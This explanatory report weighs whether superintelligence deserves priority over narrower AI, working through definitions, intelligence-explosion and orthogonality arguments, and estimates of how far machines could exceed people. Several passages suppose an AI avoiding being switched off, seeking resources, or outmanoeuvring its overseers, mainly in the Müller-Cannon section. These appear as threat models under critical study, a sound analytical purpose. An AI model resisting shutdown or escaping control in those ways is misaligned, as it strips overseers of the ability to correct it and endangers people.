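# Why superintelligence is given priority over narrower AI, and how to judge that priority

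## What is being compared, and what priority means

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed the best people in nearly all cognitive fields and professions. The idea already influences investment and politics. In 2025 Meta named its new AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs. That October, hundreds of public figures, including Nobel laureates and national security officials, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar proposed a US law to halt such work until a new cabinet department existed to oversee it. Both the builders and their opponents assume that AI of this kind matters more than AI that does a few jobs extremely well.

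*Narrow AI* performs one task or a small family of tasks, however well. Chess programs and programs that predict the shapes of proteins are examples. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) performs about as well as capable people across most cognitive tasks. This report compares superintelligence with *narrower AI*, which here means all AI short of superintelligence. Much of it is not narrow, because the term includes general systems that do not far exceed experts in most fields.

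### How many tasks, and how well

People who describe an AI as "more advanced" usually don't distinguish between how many tasks it can do and how well it does them. *Position: Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), separates the two in a grid, with rows for levels of performance and two columns, narrow and general. It measures performance against adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of people fluent in English.

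| Level | Threshold | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT and its rivals in 2023 |
| 2 Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None yet |
| 3 Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
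| 4 Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None yet |
| 5 Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold (protein structure), AlphaZero and Stockfish (chess) | Superintelligence: none yet |

AlphaFold and superintelligence are both classed as "superhuman", a term that describes their level of skill. AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure from its chemical sequence better than the world's top scientists can, but it does nothing else. Machines reached superhuman skill in some fields long ago, while superintelligence requires that level of skill across a very wide range of tasks.

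A general system's level is its minimum performance over *most* tasks, though it may do far better on some. Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks count or what share of them a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) replaces the two columns with five degrees of generality. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that these degrees depend on how many tasks a system has mastered and how diverse they are. The five degrees are more useful for assessing risk, because a system that could do half of all office work has no obvious place in a grid with two columns.

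Some researchers would drop the idea of generality. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, question whether humans are general and argue that AI should specialise and aim for superhuman skill in each speciality. They want a system that can *learn* to exceed people at anything important that people do. Their criticism of generality is fair when applied to AGI, which is measured against the breadth of human ability. It applies less to superintelligence, because a system that could learn to outdo people at anything important would raise much the same questions, however it divided the work internally.

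### What would count as superintelligence

The mathematician Irving John Good gave the oldest of the standard definitions in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and argued that it could therefore design better machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, described an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) describes systems that "exceed expert skill level in most domains" and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations.

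The most demanding definition comes from another Google DeepMind group. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) compares superintelligence with organisations. To qualify, a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

| Definition | How many fields | By what margin | Against whom | Physical work |
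|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | All intellectual activities | "Far", with no measure | The cleverest individual | Outside the definition |
| Bostrom | Virtually all | "Greatly", with no measure | Humans, otherwise unspecified | Outside the definition |
| OpenAI | Most | Any margin above expert level | Experts | Not mentioned |
| Morris and colleagues | A wide range | Any margin | Every human | Adds breadth, but not required |
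| Genewein and colleagues | Virtually all | Large, and about ten times faster | Large groups of experts | Not settled |

These definitions differ in substance. A system slightly better than the usual expert in six fields out of ten would meet OpenAI's phrase about "most domains" but none of the other definitions in the table. OpenAI also describes superintelligence in the same text as "dramatically more capable than even AGI", which suggests a wider margin without giving one. A forecast that superintelligence will arrive by some date means little unless the forecaster says which definition they are using.

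Physical work matters more than its place in the last column suggests. Surgeons, electricians and laboratory technicians work with their hands, so a machine that beat them only at the thinking part of the job would still need people or robots for the rest. The definition that opened this section is close to Bostrom's. It covers cognitive work, is stricter than OpenAI's phrase, and does not require the machine to beat a whole research field.

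Readers of American documents written since September 2026 may also mistake ordinary AI for superintelligence. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they used to write "Artificial Intelligence". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the order gives the new term the same scope as the existing legal definition of AI, so "SI" in a US government report can now refer to a spam filter.

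### Why transformative AI has a different kind of definition

*Transformative AI* is AI that brings about a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, whether the system behind it is narrow or general. The term is defined by effect because ability does not translate into effect at a fixed rate. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that a general technology changes a society only if it also keeps improving, spreads through the economy and leads to complementary inventions. Morris and colleagues deliberately leave deployment out of their levels because law, ethics or social resistance may hold back a capable system. Under their levels, a superintelligence that never left the laboratory would still count as one, though it might transform nothing.

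Large change could also come from narrower AI. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. If that rate held for six years, a workload that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million. They think it highly plausible that much of today's machine ability will become a cheap commodity even if the best systems stop improving, with consequences for jobs, education and politics.

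If we define AI by its effect, we can't apply the definition until the effect has happened. A regulator who has to decide today whether a new model needs special precautions can test what the model does, but not whether it will prove transformative.

### Where systems stand in late 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers open since 1859. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* reports that he had worked on it for about six weeks with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The next day the organisations behind Lean, a language in which computers check proofs line by line, and its mathematical library certified the result. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the formal proof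 is about 17 million lines long and cites the Oxford mathematician James Maynard's remark that no human yet fully understands it. Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances beyond his own command of the mathematics.

Genewein and colleagues list comparable software cases among the year's results. AI runs found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, each of which could give an ordinary user unauthorized privileges, and drafted repairs for them. Another run translated a 500,000-line program into a different programming language in under two weeks. Such results are still expensive to produce.

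The clearest weakness is reliability over long jobs. According to Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 notes that general-purpose systems still make basic errors in projects with many steps and produce false information. There are also signs of weak judgement, though that evidence is harder to interpret. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, reported in November on an Anthropic test of "taste" in AI safety research, roughly the sense of which work is worth doing. Once the testers removed a shortcut, scores declined from one generation of models to the next and ended up below chance. That might be a real failing, or, as he points out, the models might have a different research philosophy from the people who wrote the answers.

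Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, is more confident. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) describes a post in which he argues that the remaining gaps are no longer a matter of intelligence, only of "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". Wang has a stake in that conclusion, and the list is less reassuring than he makes it sound, because know-how, working infrastructure and experiments make up a large part of most professions.

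Researchers call this uneven profile "jagged", and it is the main reason the categories are so hard to separate. Suppose a system is superhuman in four of ten fields, at expert level in three, and below the median skilled adult in the other three. If "most tasks" means 60%, the system is an Expert AGI, because it reaches at least expert level in seven of the ten fields. If "most tasks" means 90%, the same system is not even a Competent AGI.

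Specialists disagree about whether existing AI systems are general or narrow. Morris and colleagues classify the chatbots of 2023 as general, at the lowest level. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that most experts still regard today's AI as narrow. Genewein and colleagues take the intermediate view that current models are superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. Better measurement would narrow the dispute, but *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) finds that existing tests miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

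For assessing risk, a system's profile of abilities is often more useful than its overall label. Morris and colleagues give the example of a system that develops strong chemical engineering skills before strong ethical reasoning. Such a system could be dangerous even at a modest overall level.

### Three claims in one word

Suppose a government's national risk office lists "superintelligent AI" and "misuse of specialised AI" in its register of dangers. The minister wants them ranked, and the ranking will determine how the government allocates next year's money, staff and parliamentary time.

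The definitions show a flaw in the register. Its first entry names a kind of system and its second a kind of conduct, and the leading models of late 2026 fit neither, since they are general but not superintelligent. If one of them caused an accident without anyone acting maliciously, the office would have nowhere to record it. The office can keep both entries, but it has to state where general systems short of superintelligence belong, or the ranking will leave out most of the AI now in use.

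An official who ranks superintelligence above narrower AI may mean that its effects would be larger, for good or ill. The official may also mean that it is more urgent, in that the country loses more by delaying work on it. Or the official may mean that it should get more of any additional effort, because one more analyst or one more million in funding would achieve more there than elsewhere. Strictly, *priority* means the third claim, which does not follow from the other two.

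A risk can be enormous and still allow time. If superintelligence were fifty years away, and the useful preparations took five years and went out of date quickly, the office could wait. Some forecasts leave no time to wait. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) cites experts who think superintelligence may come as soon as 2027. A risk can also be urgent but small. If criminals start to clone the voices of pensioners' relatives this month, the warning has to go out this month, even though the total loss will never approach that of a national catastrophe. And an urgent problem may already have all the people who can usefully work on it, in which case the next analyst should work on something else.

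A smaller risk can deserve priority over a larger one, as in this example with invented figures. The office measures each risk by its *expected loss*, the probability of an outcome multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose this is 1,000 units for superintelligence and 50 for misuse of specialised AI. Another million spent on superintelligence cuts the loss by only 0.01%, or 0.1 units, because nobody knows what to fund. Another million spent on misuse pays for a known remedy and cuts the loss by 2%, or 1 unit. The next million should therefore go to misuse, even though its expected loss is twenty times smaller. If the remedy would work just as well next year, urgency is not part of the reason.

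The size of the loss still matters. With 1,000 units at stake, the million spent on superintelligence would only have to remove 0.1% of the loss to match the alternative, and at 0.5% it would do five times as much good. The office's answer depends heavily on the percentage removed, which is the figure it knows least about.

Public arguments for priority often don't show that action would change the outcome. In OpenAI's 2023 text, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever write that superintelligence will be more powerful than any earlier technology, that systems above expert level are conceivable within ten years, and that superintelligence will need "special treatment and coordination", though today's risks need attention too. The first two points concern size and timing. The third follows only if inspections and coordination would change the outcome, and they offer little support for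 this beyond the hope that an international agency could track computing power and energy use. They would also exempt models below a significant threshold from licences and audits, so as not to "water down the focus" on stronger ones. By their own account of the risks, that exemption covered the systems of the time, including OpenAI's products. Their argument may still be right, but the risk office would need to see evidence that these measures would change the outcome before it moved any money.

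## Setting out the argument for priority

The case for putting superintelligence first developed over more than sixty years, and each of its main contributors supplied only part of it. Good contributed the idea of machines that design better machines. Bostrom listed the ways in which superintelligence would differ from other inventions, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky explained why intelligence should matter so much. By combining these claims as premises, an analyst can check which of them depend on superintelligence and which would also hold for weaker systems.

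### Good's machine and its proviso

Good argued that his ultraintelligent machine would surpass people in intellectual activities that include designing machines. Each machine could therefore design a better one, leaving human intelligence far behind in what he called an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

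MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, an introduction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes the passage from Good but stops just before that condition. Without it, Good's conditional claim reads as a promise. The omission also hides an odd step in his reasoning, that people would depend on the machine itself to explain how to control it. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good had already written that the result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that it was important to give them the aim of serving people.

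In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) objected that Good hadn't followed his argument far enough, because such a machine would not be humanity's tool "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins, or chimpanzees". Vinge also quoted Good's forecast that someone would probably build one before the end of the twentieth century, which nobody did. The wrong date doesn't refute Good's logic, but it is a reason for caution about his claim that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. His definition guarantees that the machine could design a better one, but not that each improvement would come as easily as the last.

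### Bostrom's eight differences

Bostrom's 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists eight ways in which superintelligence is "not just another technology". The last column of this table shows whether each also applies to narrower AI.

| Difference | Bostrom's reason | Does narrower AI share it? |
|---|---|---|
| It may be the last invention people need to make | It would do research better than any person, possibly better than all people together | No |
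| It speeds up progress in every other field | The machine would do the research | In part: a narrow tool speeds up its own field |
| It leads to more advanced superintelligence | It could design better hardware and improve its own code | In part: a weaker system could help to design its successor |
| Artificial minds are easy to copy | Hardware aside, another copy costs almost nothing | Yes, like all software |
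| It may arrive suddenly | Getting from human level to superintelligence looks easier than getting to human level | No |
| It may be an autonomous agent | General ability includes initiative and making plans | Yes, if the system is general enough to plan |
| Its motives need not be human | Designers could give it an arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips | Yes, if it pursues goals at all |
| Its psyche may not be human | A different design avoids some human errors and makes others | Yes: systems that help to prove famous theorems still make basic errors |

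Four of the eight differences already apply to systems well short of superintelligence, and two more apply in part. These six may be good reasons to worry about AI, but they don't justify giving superintelligence more attention than narrower AI. The other two are that superintelligence might leave people with nothing to invent and that it might arrive suddenly. Bostrom suggests that the final step could take days rather than years, but he gives no measurements to support this, and he describes the whole paper as a "cartoonish sketch".

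His list of what a superintelligence might quickly invent is equally speculative. It includes weapons able to disarm a nuclear power, an end to ageing, and probes that copy themselves as they travel between the stars. Most of these depend on building objects molecule by molecule, a technology that was hypothetical when he wrote. A reader can reject every item on the list and still accept the more modest claim that a better researcher would speed up research.

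Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom claims that the first superintelligence might have no rival and could defeat any attempt to interfere with its main goal. This matters more to the argument than most of his list, because a mistake in setting that goal would then be permanent. He includes subtler failures, such as a future that looks desirable today but has irreversibly lost something people need to flourish.

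He thought the overall risk would be lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", since it could help to prevent other disasters. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* is more emphatic, and opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." More recently, others have called for a ban. People can therefore agree that superintelligence matters more than any other technology and still disagree about whether to hurry it or forbid it.

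### Why intelligence might bring power

Good and Bostrom assume that a far cleverer machine would have large effects. Yudkowsky (2006) tried to explain why it would, in a draft of the chapter later published as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). He thinks the word "intelligence" misleads people by making them picture Einstein. They compare one person with another, notice that brilliant professors are often poor and powerless, and conclude that intelligence counts for little.

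His argument rests on a comparison between species. Chimpanzees don't run companies, and mice don't lead armies. Early humans had no impressive claws, teeth or armour, so another animal would have had no reason to expect much from them. Yet humans came to dominate lions and wolves by inventing things those animals could not counter. Guns and money are products of human intelligence, so their power is not evidence against its importance. On a scale of intelligence from an amoeba to a human being, everyone from the village idiot to Einstein fits into a small dot, and nothing requires machine intelligence to stop within that range.

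This is good evidence that general ability is *necessary* for the kind of power humans have, but weaker evidence that it is enough. People with brains much like ours lived for most of human history in small bands with stone tools. Farming, writing and industry came late, after people had built up knowledge over many generations and could work together in large numbers. A single brilliant machine with no resources might therefore achieve little. But a machine that has learned from most of what people have written starts with knowledge that took them millennia to collect, and a developer can make many copies of it to work together.

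Yudkowsky also warns against what he calls the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but it doesn't follow that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes, because nobody has shown that the machine would have that goal. It is the same mistake to argue that a superintelligence will wipe us out, or cure diseases, because it could. Its abilities determine how much good or harm it could do, but forecasting harm also requires an account of what it would pursue or who would instruct it.

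### The argument in five premises

Taken together, the sources support an argument of this form:

1. General cognitive ability gave humans their power over the world.
2. A system that exceeds experts in nearly all fields can do whole chains of work without human partners.
3. Anyone with enough hardware can copy such a system.
4. Its effects would therefore reach every field, and advances in one field would speed up others.
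5. Some of the losses it might cause cannot be undone.

*Conclusion:* superintelligence could change the world more than narrower AI could, and people would have fewer chances to correct a mistake.

OpenAI relies mainly on the last premise when it writes that, given the possibility of existential risk, "we can't just be reactive". But it compares superintelligence to nuclear energy and synthetic biology, neither of which is intelligent. Irreversible harm is a reason to prepare in advance for any technology that could cause it, including a narrow AI tool, so it can't justify giving superintelligence priority unless the other premises also hold.

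The conclusion is about the size of the effects and the need to prepare early. It supports giving superintelligence priority only with a sixth premise, that extra work now would improve the outcome. OpenAI describes the technical problem of making a superintelligence safe as "an open research question". That may be a reason to fund research, but it also implies that nobody could yet say what the funding would achieve.

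The premises don't all depend on the same properties. This table separates generality, skill above that of experts, and agency, meaning the system pursues a goal through many steps it chooses itself.

| Premise | Needs generality? | Needs skill above experts? | Needs an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ability gave humans power | Yes | No, human ability was enough | Yes, people act on their aims |
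| 2. Whole chains of work | Yes, because one missing skill brings back a human partner | No, competence at every step is enough | Yes, unless a person chooses every next step |
| 3. Copying | No | No | No |
| 4. Effects in every field | Yes | Only for discoveries that more experts would not have made | Not strictly, though people would slow it down by directing each step |
| 5. Irreversible losses | Not for every loss | Mainly for loss of human control | For loss of control, but not for deliberate misuse |

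The argument for priority depends less on skill above that of experts than the word "superintelligence" suggests. If a company ran a million copies of a general agent that was only as good as a competent professional in each field, the system wouldn't be superintelligent under most definitions, yet much of the argument would still apply. Vinge similarly calls a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weakly superhuman", and he thinks it would already be very hard to confine. But he doubts that speed can replace quality, since a dog's mind would not reach human insights even after a thousand years of thinking. Copies and speed provide more of the work that experts can already do, whereas skill above that of experts might lead to discoveries that no number of experts would make, or let a system outmanoeuvre the people overseeing it.

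Most of the premises therefore apply to general agents that do whole jobs as well as an ordinary professional, even though they count as narrower AI. This gives the risk office another reason to include these agents in its register.

### One medicine, two systems

Developing a new medicine is an example of a whole chain of work. Researchers choose a disease and a protein that plays a part in it. They determine the protein's shape, design a molecule that will attach to it, make the molecule, and test it in cells and animals, then in patients. Finally, they persuade a regulator that it works and is safe.

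A structure predictor such as AlphaFold performs only one of these steps. It can't judge whether the protein was worth studying or use the structure it predicts, so people do all the steps before and after.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the project takes twelve years. Finding the structure takes one year, other thinking work such as choosing the protein, designing molecules, planning trials and analysing results takes five, and laboratory work and waiting to see how patients do take six. A perfect structure predictor would save one year, or about 8%. A system that did all the thinking work ten times faster than people would cut those six years to 0.6, so the project would take 6.6 years, a saving of 45%. Even if the thinking took no time at all, the project would still take six years because of the laboratory work and waiting.

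The larger saving comes from generality and speed, and the calculation doesn't assume that the general system thinks better than experts. Better judgement would bring a separate benefit, such as fewer molecules that fail in patients after years of effort. A hundred copies of the general system could also run a hundred medicine projects at once, given enough laboratories and volunteers, and what one copy learned about a poisonous side effect could help the others. Copying the predictor would add less, because a hundred copies would produce structures faster than researchers could use them.

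Human partners slow the project down, but they also check it. The chemist who receives a predicted structure may notice that it looks wrong, and the doctor who plans the trial may doubt the choice of protein. When one system does every cognitive step, a mistaken assumption made at the beginning can persist through the whole project because nobody who thinks differently examines it. The office should therefore record the loss of these checks as a separate risk, alongside the gain in speed. This risk arises even if the system has no harmful aims.

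### When the definition contains the conclusion

Arguments for priority often go wrong over the word "intelligence". The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon collect several definitions of it in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). They quote Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, for whom intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and Stuart Russell, who calls an entity intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve what it wants.

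These definitions are useful to people who build agents. But the ability to achieve one's goals in most situations is close to what people ordinarily mean by *power*. Under such a definition, "a more intelligent system would be more powerful" is true by definition and provides no information about any actual machine.

The harm comes when a writer uses this definition at one point and a different one later:

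- A superintelligence is better than people at achieving its goals.
- This new model scores above experts on tests in nearly every field, so it is a superintelligence.
- Therefore it would get its way against people.

In the first line "superintelligence" means success at reaching goals, and in the second it means high test scores. The conclusion follows only if systems with high scores also succeed at reaching their goals, and nobody has argued that they do.

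Yudkowsky counts social skill, enthusiasm and musical talent as parts of intelligence because they all reside in the brain. He uses this broad definition to explain why a chief executive with a lower IQ may be more successful than a brilliant professor. The definition makes it easier to believe that intelligence is the source of human power, but it also means that a high score in mathematics or programming is only weak evidence that a system is very intelligent in this sense.

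The remedy is to define intelligence by performance on cognitive tasks and to treat power as a separate prediction. An analyst making that prediction has to explain how ability would turn into influence, including who would give the system money, computer accounts or access to a laboratory, and who could take them away. A simple check is to replace "intelligent" with the measurement behind it. The claim that "a system that outscores experts on written tests in nine fields out of ten could take control of a power grid" might be false, so an analyst can look for evidence about it.

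### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon mainly object to a similar shift of meaning. They take the standard argument for existential risk to have two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, the *orthogonality thesis*, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think each premise is true on some reading, but no single reading makes both true.

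A system needs *general* intelligence to escape human control, meaning the broad intelligence humans have, but more of it. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for *instrumental* intelligence, which finds good means to a given end. The difference is like that between a foot soldier, who works out how to carry out an order, and a general, who has to keep rethinking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

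A program that wants only to win at Go is harmless, however well it plays, if it thinks only about the board. To become dangerous, it has to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. But they argue that a system able to think that broadly should also be able to think that some things matter more than winning at Go. They call the line between the thoughts it supposedly can and can't have "arbitrary".

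The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He accepts that a superintelligence could think about its goals but denies that this would usually change them. To decide whether another goal is better, the system needs a standard, and the only one it has is the goal it already pursues. A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would judge a switch to protecting ecosystems by whether it led to more paperclips, which it almost never would.

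Häggström allows exceptions. If a stronger machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the first one changed its goal, and offered 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips in return, the first machine would agree, because that would leave more paperclips. In his view, the Go program can consider every thought on Müller and Cannon's list, but it would reject some as false by its own measure of value, as a clever person rejects the idea that the moon is made of green cheese.

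Häggström's reply fails if three disputed philosophical claims are all true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. If we gave each claim even odds and treated them as independent, the chance that all three hold would be one in eight. That would reduce the risk without removing it, as Häggström also concludes, though he gives no figures. Even if all three claims were true, people would be safe only if the true morality favoured keeping them alive.

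Häggström's reply assumes that a system can have a fixed final goal, which is close to what is in dispute. He partly admits this weakness. Bostrom made the same point about stable goals in 2003 but limited it to a machine with a "clearly identified top goal", and he observed that people may not have one. Today's developers shape their models through training and don't write a single supreme goal into them, so it is unclear how far the reasoning applies. Häggström shows that a very capable system with a terrible goal is *possible*, which leaves open how likely it is. A critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, warns that people who treat the possibility as a likelihood may give AI work too much priority.

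Orthogonality does not appear in any of the five premises above. They concern how far the effects would reach, and they need an assumption about goals only where the harm comes from the system pursuing its own goals. The objection could still change the risk office's ranking. If Müller and Cannon are right, a true superintelligence might reconsider a harmful goal, while a highly capable system without that kind of reflection would keep pursuing it. They say that such systems could do very significant damage if people design or use them badly. Much of the danger would then come from narrower AI.

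That reassurance depends on no system falling between the two kinds of intelligence. A system might think broadly enough to seek money and avoid being switched off, yet never seriously question its purpose. Müller and Cannon concede that the two kinds may lie on a continuum and that technical designs might fall in the middle. They also accept that they could be mistaken and that the stakes justify further study. Their objection weakens any claim that superintelligence is bound to be hostile, but it does not give the office grounds to remove the entry.

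### Benthall's reduction to narrow tasks

Müller and Cannon think a dangerous system would need a broad kind of intelligence. Sebastian Benthall, then at the University of California, Berkeley, claims instead in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2015) that the danger comes down to a few specific tasks, and that researchers can study those tasks without speculating about general intelligence.

His target is the intelligence explosion in Bostrom's 2014 book. Bostrom models the speed of improvement as the effort put into improving a system divided by the system's resistance to improvement, or *recalcitrance*:

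rate of improvement = effort ÷ recalcitrance

If a system uses its intelligence to improve itself, effort grows as it becomes more intelligent. Suppose recalcitrance stays at 1 and effort equals the system's level. The system gains one level a year at level 1 and a hundred a year at level 100, which is explosive growth. Benthall points out that recalcitrance might grow too, because the easy improvements come first. If recalcitrance also equals the system's level, the system still gains one level a year at level 100, so its growth is not explosive.

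He then tries to find out which case is more likely by examining prediction, a skill that nearly every plan requires. A system can predict better by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions, or obtaining better data. Accuracy can't rise above perfection, and the hardware limits speed. In his model, the only intelligent way for a system to improve its starting assumptions is to learn from data, and it has to interact with the world to collect that data. He concludes that a system can't improve much by rewriting its own code and would mainly need more hardware and data.

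However, a limit on performance doesn't determine how much a system can still improve. Perfect accuracy is the limit for every system, but one that is usually wrong can improve far more than one that is nearly perfect. Benthall himself calls his case "not a decisive argument".

The reduction to narrow tasks is also less complete than it looks. Someone who could predict computer networks, markets and human behaviour equally well would have a broad skill, even though "prediction" is a single word. To get the additional hardware and data he says it would lack, a system would have to earn money, negotiate with suppliers, run experiments or break into computers. Those activities draw on many kinds of ability, so the system would need general ability as soon as it had to deal with the world outside its own code.

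The five-premise argument also doesn't need an intelligence explosion. Even if recalcitrance rose so steeply that no system could improve itself, developers could still copy a system that did whole chains of work, and it could still affect every field. Benthall's analysis gives reason to doubt that advances would build on each other quickly, or that one machine would quickly leave all rivals behind. He expects many systems to compete for resources.

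The risk office can borrow his method without accepting his conclusion. Its staff cannot measure an entry called "superintelligent AI", but they can replace it with specific tasks, such as breaking into computers, persuading people, designing better AI and earning money without help. They can then test AI systems on each task and track the results from year to year. They should also test whether a single system can combine these tasks, because most of the argument depends on generality, which separate scores would not measure.

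Benthall thinks regulators of computing hardware and data storage may matter more to the future of AI than algorithm designers. OpenAI, which takes existential risk seriously, proposes tracking computing power. Sceptics of existential risk and people who worry about it can therefore support similar measures for different reasons, which makes it easier for a government to adopt one before the dispute is settled.

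## Estimating how far AI could exceed human ability

If general ability brings power, an analyst also has to estimate how far a machine's ability could exceed people's. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017) summarises three ways a machine could surpass us, which Bostrom distinguished in his 2014 book. A *speed* superintelligence thinks faster than humans. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together outperform any existing system. A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

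Speed is the easiest advantage to estimate because anyone can time a system. A model that writes 50 tokens (words or parts of words) per second produces over 35 words per second, while a good typist produces about one. The comparison is rough because people think faster than they type and models often write pages of reasoning before they answer.

The number of copies depends mainly on hardware, so an analyst can calculate it. How well the copies would cooperate is harder to predict.

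There is no unit for measuring the quality of intelligence. Bostrom illustrates differences in quality with animals that cannot reach human abilities even when "intensely trained by human instructors". Like Vinge's dog, a chimpanzee would not benefit from more time when trying to prove a theorem, and adding more chimpanzees would not help either. Nobody has observed a mind as far above ours as ours is above a chimpanzee's, so the evidence has to come from differences between people, from programs that excel at one task, and from biology. Testing abilities beyond those of the best experts is also difficult, because an examiner usually needs to know the right answer and there may be nobody who does. Formal proofs are an exception, because a computer can check a proof that no person could have found.

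### How many copies could run at once

Suppose a developer has 200,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and gets useful work out of them 30% of the time:

200,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.3 = 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second

A model's active parameters are the stored numbers it uses to produce each token, and each of them takes about two operations per token. A model with 10<sup>11</sup> active parameters that writes 50 tokens a second therefore needs:

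2 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 50 = 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second

Dividing the first result by the second gives about six million copies at once. A model ten times larger needs 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, so the same chips would run about 600,000 copies.

These inputs are round assumptions, and the answer changes in proportion to each of them. Running more copies and running each copy faster also use the same computing power. At 500 tokens a second, the chips could run only 600,000 copies of the smaller model, so an analyst shouldn't claim both the full number of copies and a higher speed.

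The calculation that gives six million copies leaves out memory, coordination and the value of each copy's work, so it doesn't show that the copies would equal six million experts.

Six million copies on 200,000 chips is 30 copies per chip. If each chip has 100 gigabytes of memory, each copy gets 3.3 gigabytes, before counting the space the model itself takes up. A copy partway through a long job has to store everything it has read and written so far. If that took 10 gigabytes, at most ten copies would fit on a chip, and the total would fall to two million. Chips that generate text also spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so 30% use may be too high an estimate.

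Dividing up the work is another difficulty. If 1% of a project has to be done in sequence by one copy at a time, no number of copies can make the project more than 100 times faster. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, which limits what they gain by pooling their answers. Suppose *n* copies estimate some quantity and the correlation between any two copies' errors is *r*. The variance of their average, as a share of one copy's variance, is:

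*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*

With a correlation of 0.5, ten copies reduce the variance to 55% of its original level and six million reduce it to 50%, so nearly all the reduction comes from the first ten.

More copies of a model help most when a correct answer is easy to recognise. If one attempt at a problem has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, and attempts are independent, 10,000 attempts will almost certainly include a solution. If the solution is a formal proof, a proof checker can pick it out, but no similar tool exists for picking the best of 10,000 foreign policies. Extra copies also don't help when a problem is beyond the model, because each attempt then has no chance of success.

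### What human expertise implies about the room above it

Sotala, then at the Foundational Research Institute, used psychology to study quality of intelligence because AI research had no precise theory of how a system acquires ability. He treated intelligence as skill at learning from few observations which actions will best serve one's goals. He looked at how human experts acquire this skill and what limits them.

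He says experts rely on detailed mental models of their field. He retells a story from the psychologist Gary Klein about a fire lieutenant whose crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The room was too hot and too quiet for a kitchen fire. The lieutenant ordered everyone out without knowing why, and then the floor collapsed. The fire was in a basement he hadn't known about. Experience had taught him how kitchen fires behave, and he sensed that this one didn't fit.

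People build good mental models of a field only if they find out when they are wrong. Sotala cites the psychologist James Shanteau, who sorted professions by how well their experienced members perform. Weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants did well, while clinical psychologists, parole officers and stock brokers did badly. Forecasters learn the next day whether it rained, but an intelligence analyst may face a new kind of problem each time and never learn the answer. A machine doing the analyst's job would also lack that feedback, so its advantage over people could be large in some fields and small in others.

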